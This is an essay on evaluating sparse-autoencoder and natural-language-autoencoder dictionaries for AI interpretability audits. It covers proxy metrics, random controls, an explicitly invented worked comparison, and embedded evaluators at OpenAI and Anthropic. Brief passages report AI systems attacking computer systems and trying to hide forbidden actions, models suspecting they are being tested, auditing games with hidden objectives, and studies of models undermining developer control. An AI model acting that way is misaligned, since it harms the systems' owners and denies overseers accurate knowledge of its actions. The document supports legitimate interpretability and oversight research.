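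Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help auditors think of explanations. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude models trained before it appeared, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made the guesses easier. Even so, auditors may often need more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them.

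OpenAI's 2025 paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses SAEs to study the broad misbehaviour that develops when a model learns a narrow task, and connects it to latents for particular personas. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the paper as an example of SAEs exposing features linked to problematic behaviour. The researchers knew which models misbehaved before they looked for the latents, so their work supports using SAEs to explain a known problem rather than to discover an unknown one, which is what an auditing game tests.

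### Does any proxy metric predict audit success?

No proxy metric has been shown to predict audit success. To test whether one does, researchers would have to give the same investigators several dictionaries for the same target models, score each dictionary on fidelity, readability and other metrics, and check whether the better-scoring ones led to more successful audits. No published study appears to have done this. AuditBench and the NLA comparison each used one SAE, and Karvonen and colleagues used one for each language model.

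When an audit compares types of tool and prompting beats an SAE, the auditor learns to start with prompting, but not whether a more faithful or more readable SAE would have done better than the one tested. The SAE might have failed because it lacked the right latent, because the latent had a poor description, or because the agent overlooked it. Each explanation would make a different metric important.

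Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with different training data comes closest. The same audit could succeed with one SAE and fail with the other, depending on whether the SAE's training text included the planted documents. But none of the usual scores measures that difference, so two dictionaries could have the same explained variance, L0 and readability on general text even though only one had a latent for the planted research.

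A comparison of only two dictionaries also can't validate a metric. A metric unrelated to audit success would rank two dictionaries correctly half the time, but it would rank five correctly only once in 120 attempts on average. A study of five or more dictionaries would therefore be much more informative.

There is more direct evidence for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B as training improved their reconstructions. They tested whether the descriptions revealed facts that the model could not reliably report itself, such as when a passage from a book was written. They also tested whether the descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps, but after that the scores diverged:

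| Test | Change from step 100 to step 500 |
|---|---|
| Finding a secret word that the model had learned to withhold | Improved for most of the period |
| Detecting a concept added to the activations | Improved for most of the period |
| Identifying the effect of a misleading hint | Little change |
| Estimating the age of a blog's author | Little change |
| Dating a passage from a book | Declined |
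| Identifying the method behind an unexplained answer in mathematics | Declined |

Reconstruction kept improving throughout. A very poor reconstruction was therefore a bad sign, but beyond a certain point better reconstruction did not reliably make an NLA more useful for an audit. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that, as training continues, the verbaliser may replace information an auditor wants with details that help the reconstructor more. Something similar could happen in an SAE, whose training also rewards reconstruction, but an SAE might behave differently because it describes activations with a fixed set of latents. Even these tests measured only what the descriptions revealed, and investigators did not use the descriptions in a complete audit.

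## How the choice of metric has shaped what is reported

Research groups have had to present their dictionaries without knowing which scores predict success in an audit, or in most other uses. The table shows which scores they relied on in eleven papers and releases from 2023 to 2026. The last column shows whether the main comparison included dictionaries retrained from a different random seed. BatchTopK comes from a 2024 paper by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda.

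| Paper or release | Main result | Other evidence | Compared with | Repeat training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Readability | L0, loss recovered | Neurons | Two copies of the language model with different seeds |
| Gated, 2024 | Loss recovered against L0 | Shrinkage, human ratings | ReLU with 50% more latents | None |
| TopK, 2024 | MSE against L0 | Language-model loss, probes, explainability, ablation sparsity | ReLU, Gated and one other design | None |
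| JumpReLU, 2024 | Fidelity against L0 | Human and automated readability | Gated, TopK | None |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Increase in loss against L0 | Variance left unexplained | Its own dictionaries at other locations and widths | One seed throughout |
| BatchTopK, 2024 | Fidelity at a given L0 | – | TopK, JumpReLU | None |
| Matryoshka, 2025 | Absorption, probing, concept removal | Variance explained, readability | Mainly BatchTopK | None |
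| SAEBench, 2025 | Eight metrics side by side | Effects of width, sparsity and training length | Seven designs, some supervised methods | None |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 (announcement) | Coverage of the Gemma 3 models | – | The first Gemma Scope | None |
| SynthSAEBench, 2026 | Match with known features | Variance explained | Five designs, linear probes | Five per setting |
| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Gap to partly random controls | Recovery on artificial data | Three kinds of control | Three per setting |

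In 2023 Bricken and colleagues argued mainly that latents were easier to understand than neurons, and reported L0 and loss recovered as supporting figures. Rajamanoharan and colleagues made those two figures the main result of the Gated paper. All five entries from 2024 lead with fidelity at a given sparsity. Papers that measured readability used it to check that the new design was no worse, and the human ratings never clearly separated two designs. SAEBench, first released in December 2024, gave groups other results to lead with, and the Matryoshka paper led with such results three months later. Tests against known answers, random controls and repeat runs became prominent only in 2026.

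The lack of repeat runs makes some results in the Gated paper hard to interpret. On a few of its curves, fidelity unexpectedly falls in places as the number of active latents rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Because there is only one dictionary at each setting, readers can't tell how much of the gap between two curves comes from the same difficulties.

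### Gemma Scope and its successor

When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they wrote that there was "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for a dictionary or its latents. They then reported the usual curve, with the increase in the language model's loss as the primary measure of fidelity. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, wrote in a reply to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

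The curve also affected what the team built, because plotting it requires several dictionaries at every location, each with a different sparsity. The team therefore released more than 2,000 sets of weights for the roughly 400 SAEs in its main count. It stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, partly so that it could retrain at a new sparsity without running the language model again. Users could choose a sparsity, but the two scores gave them little help because one improves as the other gets worse.

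The Gemma Scope 2 announcement, sixteen months later, leads with the suite's coverage of newer language models, every layer and chat models instead of a score. But the benchmark results of early 2025 seem to have influenced the design. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training even though it lowers fidelity somewhat, which a team that cared only about the fidelity curve would have had no reason to do. The company said that the method helps dictionaries detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the first suite.

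### New designs with their own measures

The Gated paper also introduced a measure of shrinkage, the bias towards low firing strengths that its design was meant to fix. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the effect with a number γ, where 1/γ is the factor by which one should stretch the reconstructions to minimise their error. In the toy example with four latents, x is (1, 2, 1) and the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6, 0.8), so

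$$\frac{1}{\gamma} = \frac{x\cdot\hat x}{\hat x\cdot\hat x} = \frac{5.2}{4.64} = 1.12$$

and γ is 0.89. An unbiased dictionary has a γ of 1, and Gated SAEs came close to that.

Later work followed the same pattern. The Matryoshka design targets absorption, and its authors led with absorption scores. Zhang and Wang compare such additions to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once added to rescue a wrong model of the planets. They argue that researchers kept adding metrics without first saying what a dictionary is for. Their own answer is that it should supply units for explaining a model's behaviour, from which they derive five requirements:

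- Each latent stands for one concept.
- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- The dictionary covers all the relevant concepts.
- No latent is dead.
- Only a few latents are active on any input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

This gives each metric a purpose, but it doesn't remove the need for proxies. Zhang and Wang still measure coverage by reconstruction fidelity, which changes little when a dictionary misses rare concepts. They also introduced two measures, one for readability among dominant latents and one for redundancy. A measure built to detect one fault is useful if other groups adopt it, as they have with the measure of absorption, but it is weaker evidence when only the people whose design it favours have used it.

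### Progress on one measure only

Several designs looked like clear progress on the measure that their inventors led with, and less so on another:

| Comparison | Clear advantage | Little or no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gated over ReLU | Loss recovered | Human ratings |
| TopK over Gated | Language-model loss | MSE |
| JumpReLU over Gated and TopK | Fidelity, by a small margin | Human ratings |
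| Matryoshka over BatchTopK | Absorption | Variance explained, where it was slightly worse |
| Matching Pursuit over Matryoshka, with 4,096 latents | Reconstruction | Match with known features, where it was worse |

The TopK row comes from two experiments by Gao and colleagues. One compared MSE for dictionaries of 32,768 latents, and the other compared language-model loss for dictionaries of 131,072, so the difference in width may explain part of the contrast.

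The choice of metric can change comparisons between locations in the model as well as between dictionary designs. In Gemma Scope, dictionaries for the residual stream raised the model's loss more than dictionaries for the output of a single attention or MLP (neuron) layer, but all had roughly the same unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that large errors in one layer's output have little effect on the loss because each layer adds only a small part of the residual stream.

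Loss recovered could rank one dictionary above another that raises the loss less. Suppose a residual-stream dictionary raises the loss by 0.30, and removing the residual stream raises it by 10. The dictionary has recovered 97% of the loss. If a single-layer dictionary raises the loss by 0.03, and removing that layer raises it by 0.30, it has recovered only 90%, although it raises the loss by a tenth as much as the residual-stream dictionary.

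The wording of results matters too. The abstract of the Gated paper calls the two designs "similarly interpretable", which sounds like a finding of equality. Only the body of the paper reports that the ratings were inconclusive.

### The range of sparsity

The main figure in the Gated paper covers L0 values from 2 to 200. Gao and colleagues mostly compared designs at 32 or 128 active latents. SAEBench used L0 targets from 20 to 640 but drew its main conclusion about Matryoshka from those between 40 and 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated that the best L0 for two small language models was about 200, which is at the upper end of both the Gated figure and the range SAEBench used for its Matryoshka conclusion.

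The fidelity score gives researchers a reason to keep L0 low. As L0 approaches the number of entries in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial for any design, so the curves barely distinguish between designs, and Gao and colleagues say their formula for predicting error holds only when few latents are active. People also find short explanations easier to use, which is the reason Zhang and Wang give for requiring sparsity. Neither the fidelity reason nor the ease-of-use reason depends on how many features the language model itself uses at once.

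A low L0 can also have a drawback that the curve doesn't show. Zhang and Wang found that sparser dictionaries concentrate more of their firing strength in a few dominant latents. For GPT-2 small, this held in 17 of the 18 combinations of width and design they examined. They leave open whether pressure for sparsity splits activations into finer concepts or mostly suppresses the weaker latents.

### What the scores left out

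Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer because they wanted researchers to be able to trace computations through a whole model. But their main score measures the damage from inserting one SAE at a time, not the combined damage from inserting the many SAEs that such tracing requires.

None of the main scores counts duplicates among the release's 30 million latents, so there is no estimate of how many different concepts they cover.

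Cost explains one of the gaps in what is reported. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether descriptions of latents were too broad. For example, the description "stop" got a high automated score for a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Testing for this with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they used simple token patterns instead. The patterns for TopK latents covered over 1.5 times as much of a latent's firing as those for ReLU latents, with slightly more false matches.

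### Stated reasons and inferred motives

The published record shows what groups measured and which result they put first, but not why. Cammarata describes the field as "designing increasingly sophisticated reconstruction objectives and usually ignoring the original" network. This is partly fair, since MSE and explained variance can be calculated from stored activations alone, but language-model loss and RAVEL both require running the original model. Cammarata is also arguing for a rival approach based on neurons.

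Some evidence suggests that groups did not choose fidelity because it flattered their work. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the older design 50% more latents, which made their own improvement harder to show. Gao and colleagues put their less flattering result for GPT-4, the comparison by training compute, in the main text and the 98.2% loss recovered in a footnote. The Matryoshka paper reported that its design reconstructed slightly worse.

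Researchers also gave practical reasons for their choices. They had no labels for a model's true features, other measures were noisy or expensive, and keeping an old measure let them compare their results with earlier papers. These reasons are enough to explain the pattern without assuming any intent to mislead. Selective publication could still have contributed, because researchers might never have written up a design with a worse curve and no other score in its favour. We can't tell from published papers how often that happened.

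### The case for shared proxies

A defender of the fidelity curve can say that it let groups build on one another's work. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that a Gated SAE with shared encoder weights is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a threshold for each latent. Several of those researchers then based JumpReLU on that threshold, and Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope. Gao and colleagues reduced dead latents from as many as 90% without countermeasures to 7% in their largest dictionary, which is an improvement whatever one thinks a dictionary is for.

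Fidelity is also regular enough to predict. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalised MSE of a dictionary with n latents, k of them active, as

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.36 for a dictionary of one million latents and 0.30 for one of 16 million. The second term contributes 0.20 in both cases, and widening the dictionary does not remove it. No comparable formula exists for readability or success in audits.

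SAEBench gives this defence some support. ReLU, the oldest design, did worse than the newer ones on absorption and RAVEL as well as fidelity, so some of the progress on the curve carried over to other measures. The case is weaker for progress since ReLU was replaced. Most of the later designs were hard to tell apart in SAEBench, and Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing across eight designs. The proxy was also less shared than it looked, because the Gated, TopK and Gemma Scope teams each used a different main measure of fidelity.

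### How priorities have moved

Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority in 2025. That December, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues explained the broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they considered directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, and wanted to judge progress by results on practical test tasks.

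Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the previous year it had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The new priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

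Lindsey gives several reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may reveal less in future. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to such behaviour. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses tools that do this translation in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

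These reasons don't show that poor dictionary metrics caused the change. Better metrics might have revealed the limits of dictionaries sooner, but that is a guess. Dictionary research at Anthropic has also continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, includes work on "turn-averaged" SAEs and calls SAEs a valuable tool.

### Reconstruction as the target again

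The training of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) again rewards reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, an explanation counts as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked what else changed as training raised the variance explained from its starting level of 30–40%:

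| Property of the descriptions | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on five tests with known answers | Improved, sometimes only a little |
| False claims about the text | Stayed roughly as common |
| Quality of the writing | Declined |
| Signs of a hidden code in the wording | Few throughout |

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on one of the five tests, a classification task. It explained less variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests. The comparison is weak evidence because the language models differ, but it doesn't support ranking NLAs of different models by reconstruction.

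The team tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructions depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Deleting a single true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for identifying false claims.

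Unlike most of the 2024 papers on SAEs, the NLA work also includes a practical contest, an auditing game with a hidden objective. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

Some uses have no known answer to score against. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe what the model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation in ways that should raise or lower suspicion, such as making a test more realistic. The measured rate moved as they expected. This supports using the measure to compare situations, but it doesn't establish that 26% is correct.

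The NLA study shares a weakness with the early SAE papers. Its training curves show one NLA for each of three Claude models, with settings chosen separately for each, so readers can't tell from them how much the results would change if the team trained the same NLA again.

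## How an independent party can compare two groups' dictionaries

Each group decides which scores to publish and how often to repeat the training, so comparing their papers rarely shows which dictionary is better. An independent party can learn more by testing both dictionaries under the same conditions. Some of the steps below come from published advice. SAEBench includes a short guide for people who test new designs, Korznikov and colleagues end their paper on partly random controls with a four-step checklist, and Chanin's audit explains how to tell a real difference from noise. The other steps are ordinary experimental practice.

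### Purpose, matching and sparsity

The evaluator first has to decide what the dictionary is for, because the purpose determines which score counts most. Fidelity matters most for tracing a whole computation, while probing with one latent matters more for finding the latent that tracks a known concept.

An evaluator can decide which of two released dictionaries to download by scoring both. To show that one method of making dictionaries is better, the evaluator has to train several with each method, since either release may have come from a lucky run.

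Both dictionaries should describe the same layer of the same model, and the evaluator should score them on the same new text and handle special tokens the same way. An evaluator who retrains them should also give both methods the same width and training text. Training on the same amount of text can still take different amounts of compute. Karvonen and colleagues note that compute in SAEBench grew in proportion to width. Reporting training time alongside the number of training tokens lets readers judge whether a gain justifies any extra training time.

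Each method also needs training settings that suit it. The first version of SAEBench found low absorption in ReLU dictionaries, but the result reversed once the team trained them better. To guard against this, an evaluator can ask each group for its training settings and check that a retrained dictionary scores about as well as the released one.

The next step is to train each method at several sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues recommend L0 values from 20 to 200, because many scores rise or fall with L0. A method with more active latents can look better on RAVEL, the attribute-editing test, for that reason alone. Since the best L0 for two small models seems to be about 200, it makes sense to include at least one higher value.

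### Baselines and repeated runs

The checklist from Korznikov and colleagues starts with three controls: the frozen decoder, the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder. The evaluator trains them with the same data and settings as the dictionary being tested. The frozen decoder's random directions should vary the same way real activations do, while the other two controls start from uniformly random directions. The evaluator then scores the controls on whichever metrics the dictionary's makers cite as evidence of real features. If a dictionary barely beats its controls on a metric, its lead over a rival on that metric is weak evidence that it has found more of the model's features.

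Comparing both dictionaries with a simpler method, such as a linear probe for detection or a prompt for steering, shows whether the task needs a dictionary at all.

The number of training runs should depend on the score. When Chanin compared close variants of the Matryoshka design, differences between training runs accounted for 71% of the variation in SAEBench's original one-latent probing score, 8% in the newer SAE Probes version, and almost none in explained variance. One run per method may therefore be enough to compare explained variance, but not scores on the original probing test. Evaluating the same dictionary again does not add a training run, so three dictionaries evaluated five times each provide only three independent results about a method.

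An independent party also needs to check the scoring code. Chanin first scored a public Gemma Scope dictionary and compared the results with those the SAEBench team had published. Eight of the nine scores agreed to within 0.012. Chanin also had to patch SAEBench's RAVEL code, which crashed with a recent version of a standard software library.

### New concepts and a rule set in advance

SAEBench's tests are public, so a group can tune a dictionary to them without meaning to. Suppose a group trains 20 equally good versions, evaluates each once and publishes the highest score. With the noise that Chanin measured in one-latent probing, the published score will be about 0.017 too high on average.

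The evaluator should test both dictionaries on concepts their makers have not seen, choosing concepts that suit the purpose and labelling the texts before looking at either dictionary. Concepts chosen from one dictionary's descriptions would favour that dictionary, which would probably have a matching latent for each. A handful of concepts is too few. Chanin attributes the reliability of SAE Probes partly to its much larger number of datasets. Dictionary makers can see the concepts once they are published, so it helps to keep some back for the next comparison.

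Before scoring anything, the evaluator should also write down the smallest difference that would matter for the purpose. Together with a margin of error, this allows three verdicts:

- One dictionary leads if the difference is at least that large and the margin excludes zero.
- The dictionaries are tied if every difference within the margin is too small to matter.
- In all other cases the result is open, and more runs might settle it.

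Naming one main score in advance also helps, because five scores at three L0 values give 15 comparisons. If the dictionaries were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one comparison falsely showed one dictionary ahead at the usual 95% standard.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. Group A claims its dictionary is more faithful and more readable, and group B claims its own is better at isolating concepts. Each dictionary uses 32,768 latents to describe the same layer of the same model. An evaluator trains each group's method three times at each of three L0 values. The evaluator also trains the controls for each method three times at an L0 of 100.

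The margin of error comes from Chanin's formula for repeated evaluations, which works equally well for training runs:

$$\text{margin} = t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}} = 2.78 \times 0.816 \times s \approx 2.27\,s$$

S is the number of runs per method, and s is the standard deviation across runs of the same method. The table shows the invented averages at an L0 of 100.

| Score | A | B | Best control | s | A minus B | Smallest difference that matters |
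|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.860 | 0.820 | 0.790 | 0.003 | +0.040 ± 0.007 | 0.02 |
| One-latent probing, public concepts | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.716 | 0.006 | −0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.02 |
| One-latent probing, new concepts | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.711 | 0.006 | −0.024 ± 0.014 | 0.02 |
| Readability | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.828 | 0.008 | +0.006 ± 0.018 | 0.03 |
| RAVEL | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.030 | −0.030 ± 0.068 | 0.03 |

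The results support Group A's claim about fidelity but not its claim about readability. The true difference in readability probably lies between −0.012 and +0.024, and the evaluator had decided that anything below 0.03 was too small to matter, so the two dictionaries are tied on readability. Neither clearly beats the best control on that measure, so these scores don't show that either group has found real features.

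Group B's claim holds at this L0, but its lead is smaller on the new concepts. A's score was 0.010 lower on the new concepts than on the public ones, perhaps because the new ones were slightly harder. B's score fell by 0.027, so part of its lead on the public concepts may have come from tuning or luck.

The RAVEL comparison is inconclusive, not a tie, because B could be better by almost 0.10 or worse by almost 0.04. If s stayed the same, reducing the margin to 0.03 would take nine runs per method.

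The results at other levels of sparsity limit B's claim further:

| L0 | Explained variance, A | Explained variance, B | Probing on new concepts, A | Probing on new concepts, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.721 | 0.752 |
| 100 | 0.860 | 0.820 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| 300 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.774 | 0.776 |

B leads on probing by similar margins at 50 and 100, but the two are tied at 300. If group A had published only its results at 300 and group B only its results at 50, A would have seemed better on both scores.

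The choice therefore depends on the purpose. The evaluator also trained a linear probe on the raw activations, which scored 0.880 on the new concepts.

| Purpose | Choice |
|---|---|
| Replacing activations to trace a computation | A |
| Finding one latent for a known concept | B at an L0 of 50 or 100, either at 300 |
| Detecting a concept that has labelled examples | Neither, because the linear probe is better |
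| Browsing latents by their descriptions | Either |
| Editing one attribute of an entity | No verdict without more runs |
| Searching a model for a hidden problem | No verdict without a trial audit |

This comparison is affordable for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. It needs 18 dictionaries and 18 controls. Chanin reports that training a dictionary of this width on 300 million tokens took about three hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip. At that rate, all 36 would take about 108 hours. Scoring them on fidelity, SAE Probes and RAVEL would add roughly 18 to 42 hours. Using a language model to judge readability costs extra, but Chanin paid only about $30 for 20 such evaluations.

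### Different widths, layers and models

A wider dictionary has an advantage in fidelity, and its extra latents may also raise its probing score by chance. An evaluator who can't match the widths can train a dictionary with a frozen encoder at each width to see how much of the probing score comes from width alone.

Differences between layers can be larger than differences between good and bad dictionaries. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained BatchTopK dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.72 on one-latent probing. At layer 19, even the soft-frozen control scored 0.76, and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.81. RAVEL scores, by contrast, were much lower at layer 19. Differences in raw scores across layers would therefore mostly reflect the layers rather than the quality of the dictionaries.

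The evaluator can compare each dictionary's lead over the best control at its own layer. On probing, those leads were 0.03 at layer 12 and 0.05 at layer 19, but the results varied too much between runs for three runs to show which lead is larger. If the dictionaries are meant for a single task, such as detecting harmful requests, the evaluator can instead let each group choose its best layer and compare the final results.

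Dictionaries for different models are even harder to compare. On the SAEBench website, Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their metrics are meant for dictionaries of the same model. They scored dictionaries for Pythia-1B and for a copy with random weights. The dictionaries for the trained model generally did much better, but not on TPP, which measures how far a probe's accuracy falls when latents are switched off. Probes on the random model started from a much lower accuracy. To compare two methods whose makers used different models, an evaluator can train both methods on both models. If only the released files are available, the evaluator can only compare each dictionary with simpler methods on its own model.

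### Transcoders and closed models

A transcoder has to predict the output of a block of neurons from the block's input, whereas an SAE trained on that output receives it as input. These tasks differ in difficulty, even when the explained variance is the same. An evaluator can replace the block's output with each dictionary's output and compare how much the language model's loss increases, but the SAE still has the advantage of having seen the block's output. Tests of what users can do with the latents, such as finding a concept or editing an attribute, are fairer. Korznikov and colleagues say that their controls could also be applied to transcoders, but they haven't tried this and don't claim that the gaps would be similar. Natural language autoencoders have no latents, so the only fair way to compare them with an SAE is on a shared task.

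Outsiders can't run dictionaries for closed models, such as Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet or OpenAI's for GPT-4. If the company publishes its training method, others can try it on an open model, but that tests the method and not the dictionary. Alternatively, the evaluator can write the scoring code and the new concepts, and the company can run the tests and return the scores. Asking the company to also score a shuffled dictionary and a random one would help catch mistakes, though not deliberate cheating. Otherwise, the evaluator has to work inside the company.

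### Evaluators who also build dictionaries

Many of the people who know enough to compare dictionaries also build them. Karvonen and Rager trained the dictionaries in SAEBench and helped run the evaluations, and Karvonen also helped write the Matryoshka paper. Korznikov and Galichin, who led the work on partly random controls, had earlier proposed their own design, OrtSAE. Chanin helped write SAEBench, SynthSAEBench and the paper that introduced BeFOND.

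These overlaps don't show that anyone's results are biased. Chanin's audit advises against two of the tests in SAEBench, which is some evidence of independence. But whoever designs a benchmark chooses the concepts, the range of L0 and the training settings, and any of these can change which dictionary design scores best. Someone who also builds dictionaries may make those choices with a favourite design in mind, or develop a design that happens to suit the benchmark. A comparison is more convincing if both groups agree to the plan beforehand, someone else writes the new concepts, and the evaluator publishes every run.

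### Access inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would let some evaluators work inside the companies.

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire is the clearest case of an outside group getting access to a lab's models for interpretability. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to analyse the insides of models, mainly to monitor and debug training. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work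 for OpenAI". Goodfire also makes dictionaries, so it would be a competitor in many comparisons, not a neutral judge.

The other agreements at OpenAI are mainly about behaviour and safeguards:

- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The access that Mowshowitz lists consists of saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records.
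- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. One of their questions is whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable, which might involve activations but doesn't have to.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cover a few models, their unedited written reasoning, test materials and transcripts. They mention neither activations nor dictionaries, though Transluce may use some of its own tools.

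Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR as having "employee-like access" at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff can use Anthropic's internal tools. These might include its dictionaries, but general permission to use internal tools doesn't establish that METR can train controls for the dictionaries or publish their scores.

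Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Rules about money don't cover an evaluator's interest in its own dictionary design, so evaluators comparing dictionaries would need to disclose that interest separately.

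Publishing results may be harder than getting access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions. Similar redactions in a comparison of dictionaries could leave readers with a verdict but no scores to check it against. A table of scores reveals much less about a model than the dictionary would, so an evaluator has a good case for getting permission in advance to publish the scores.
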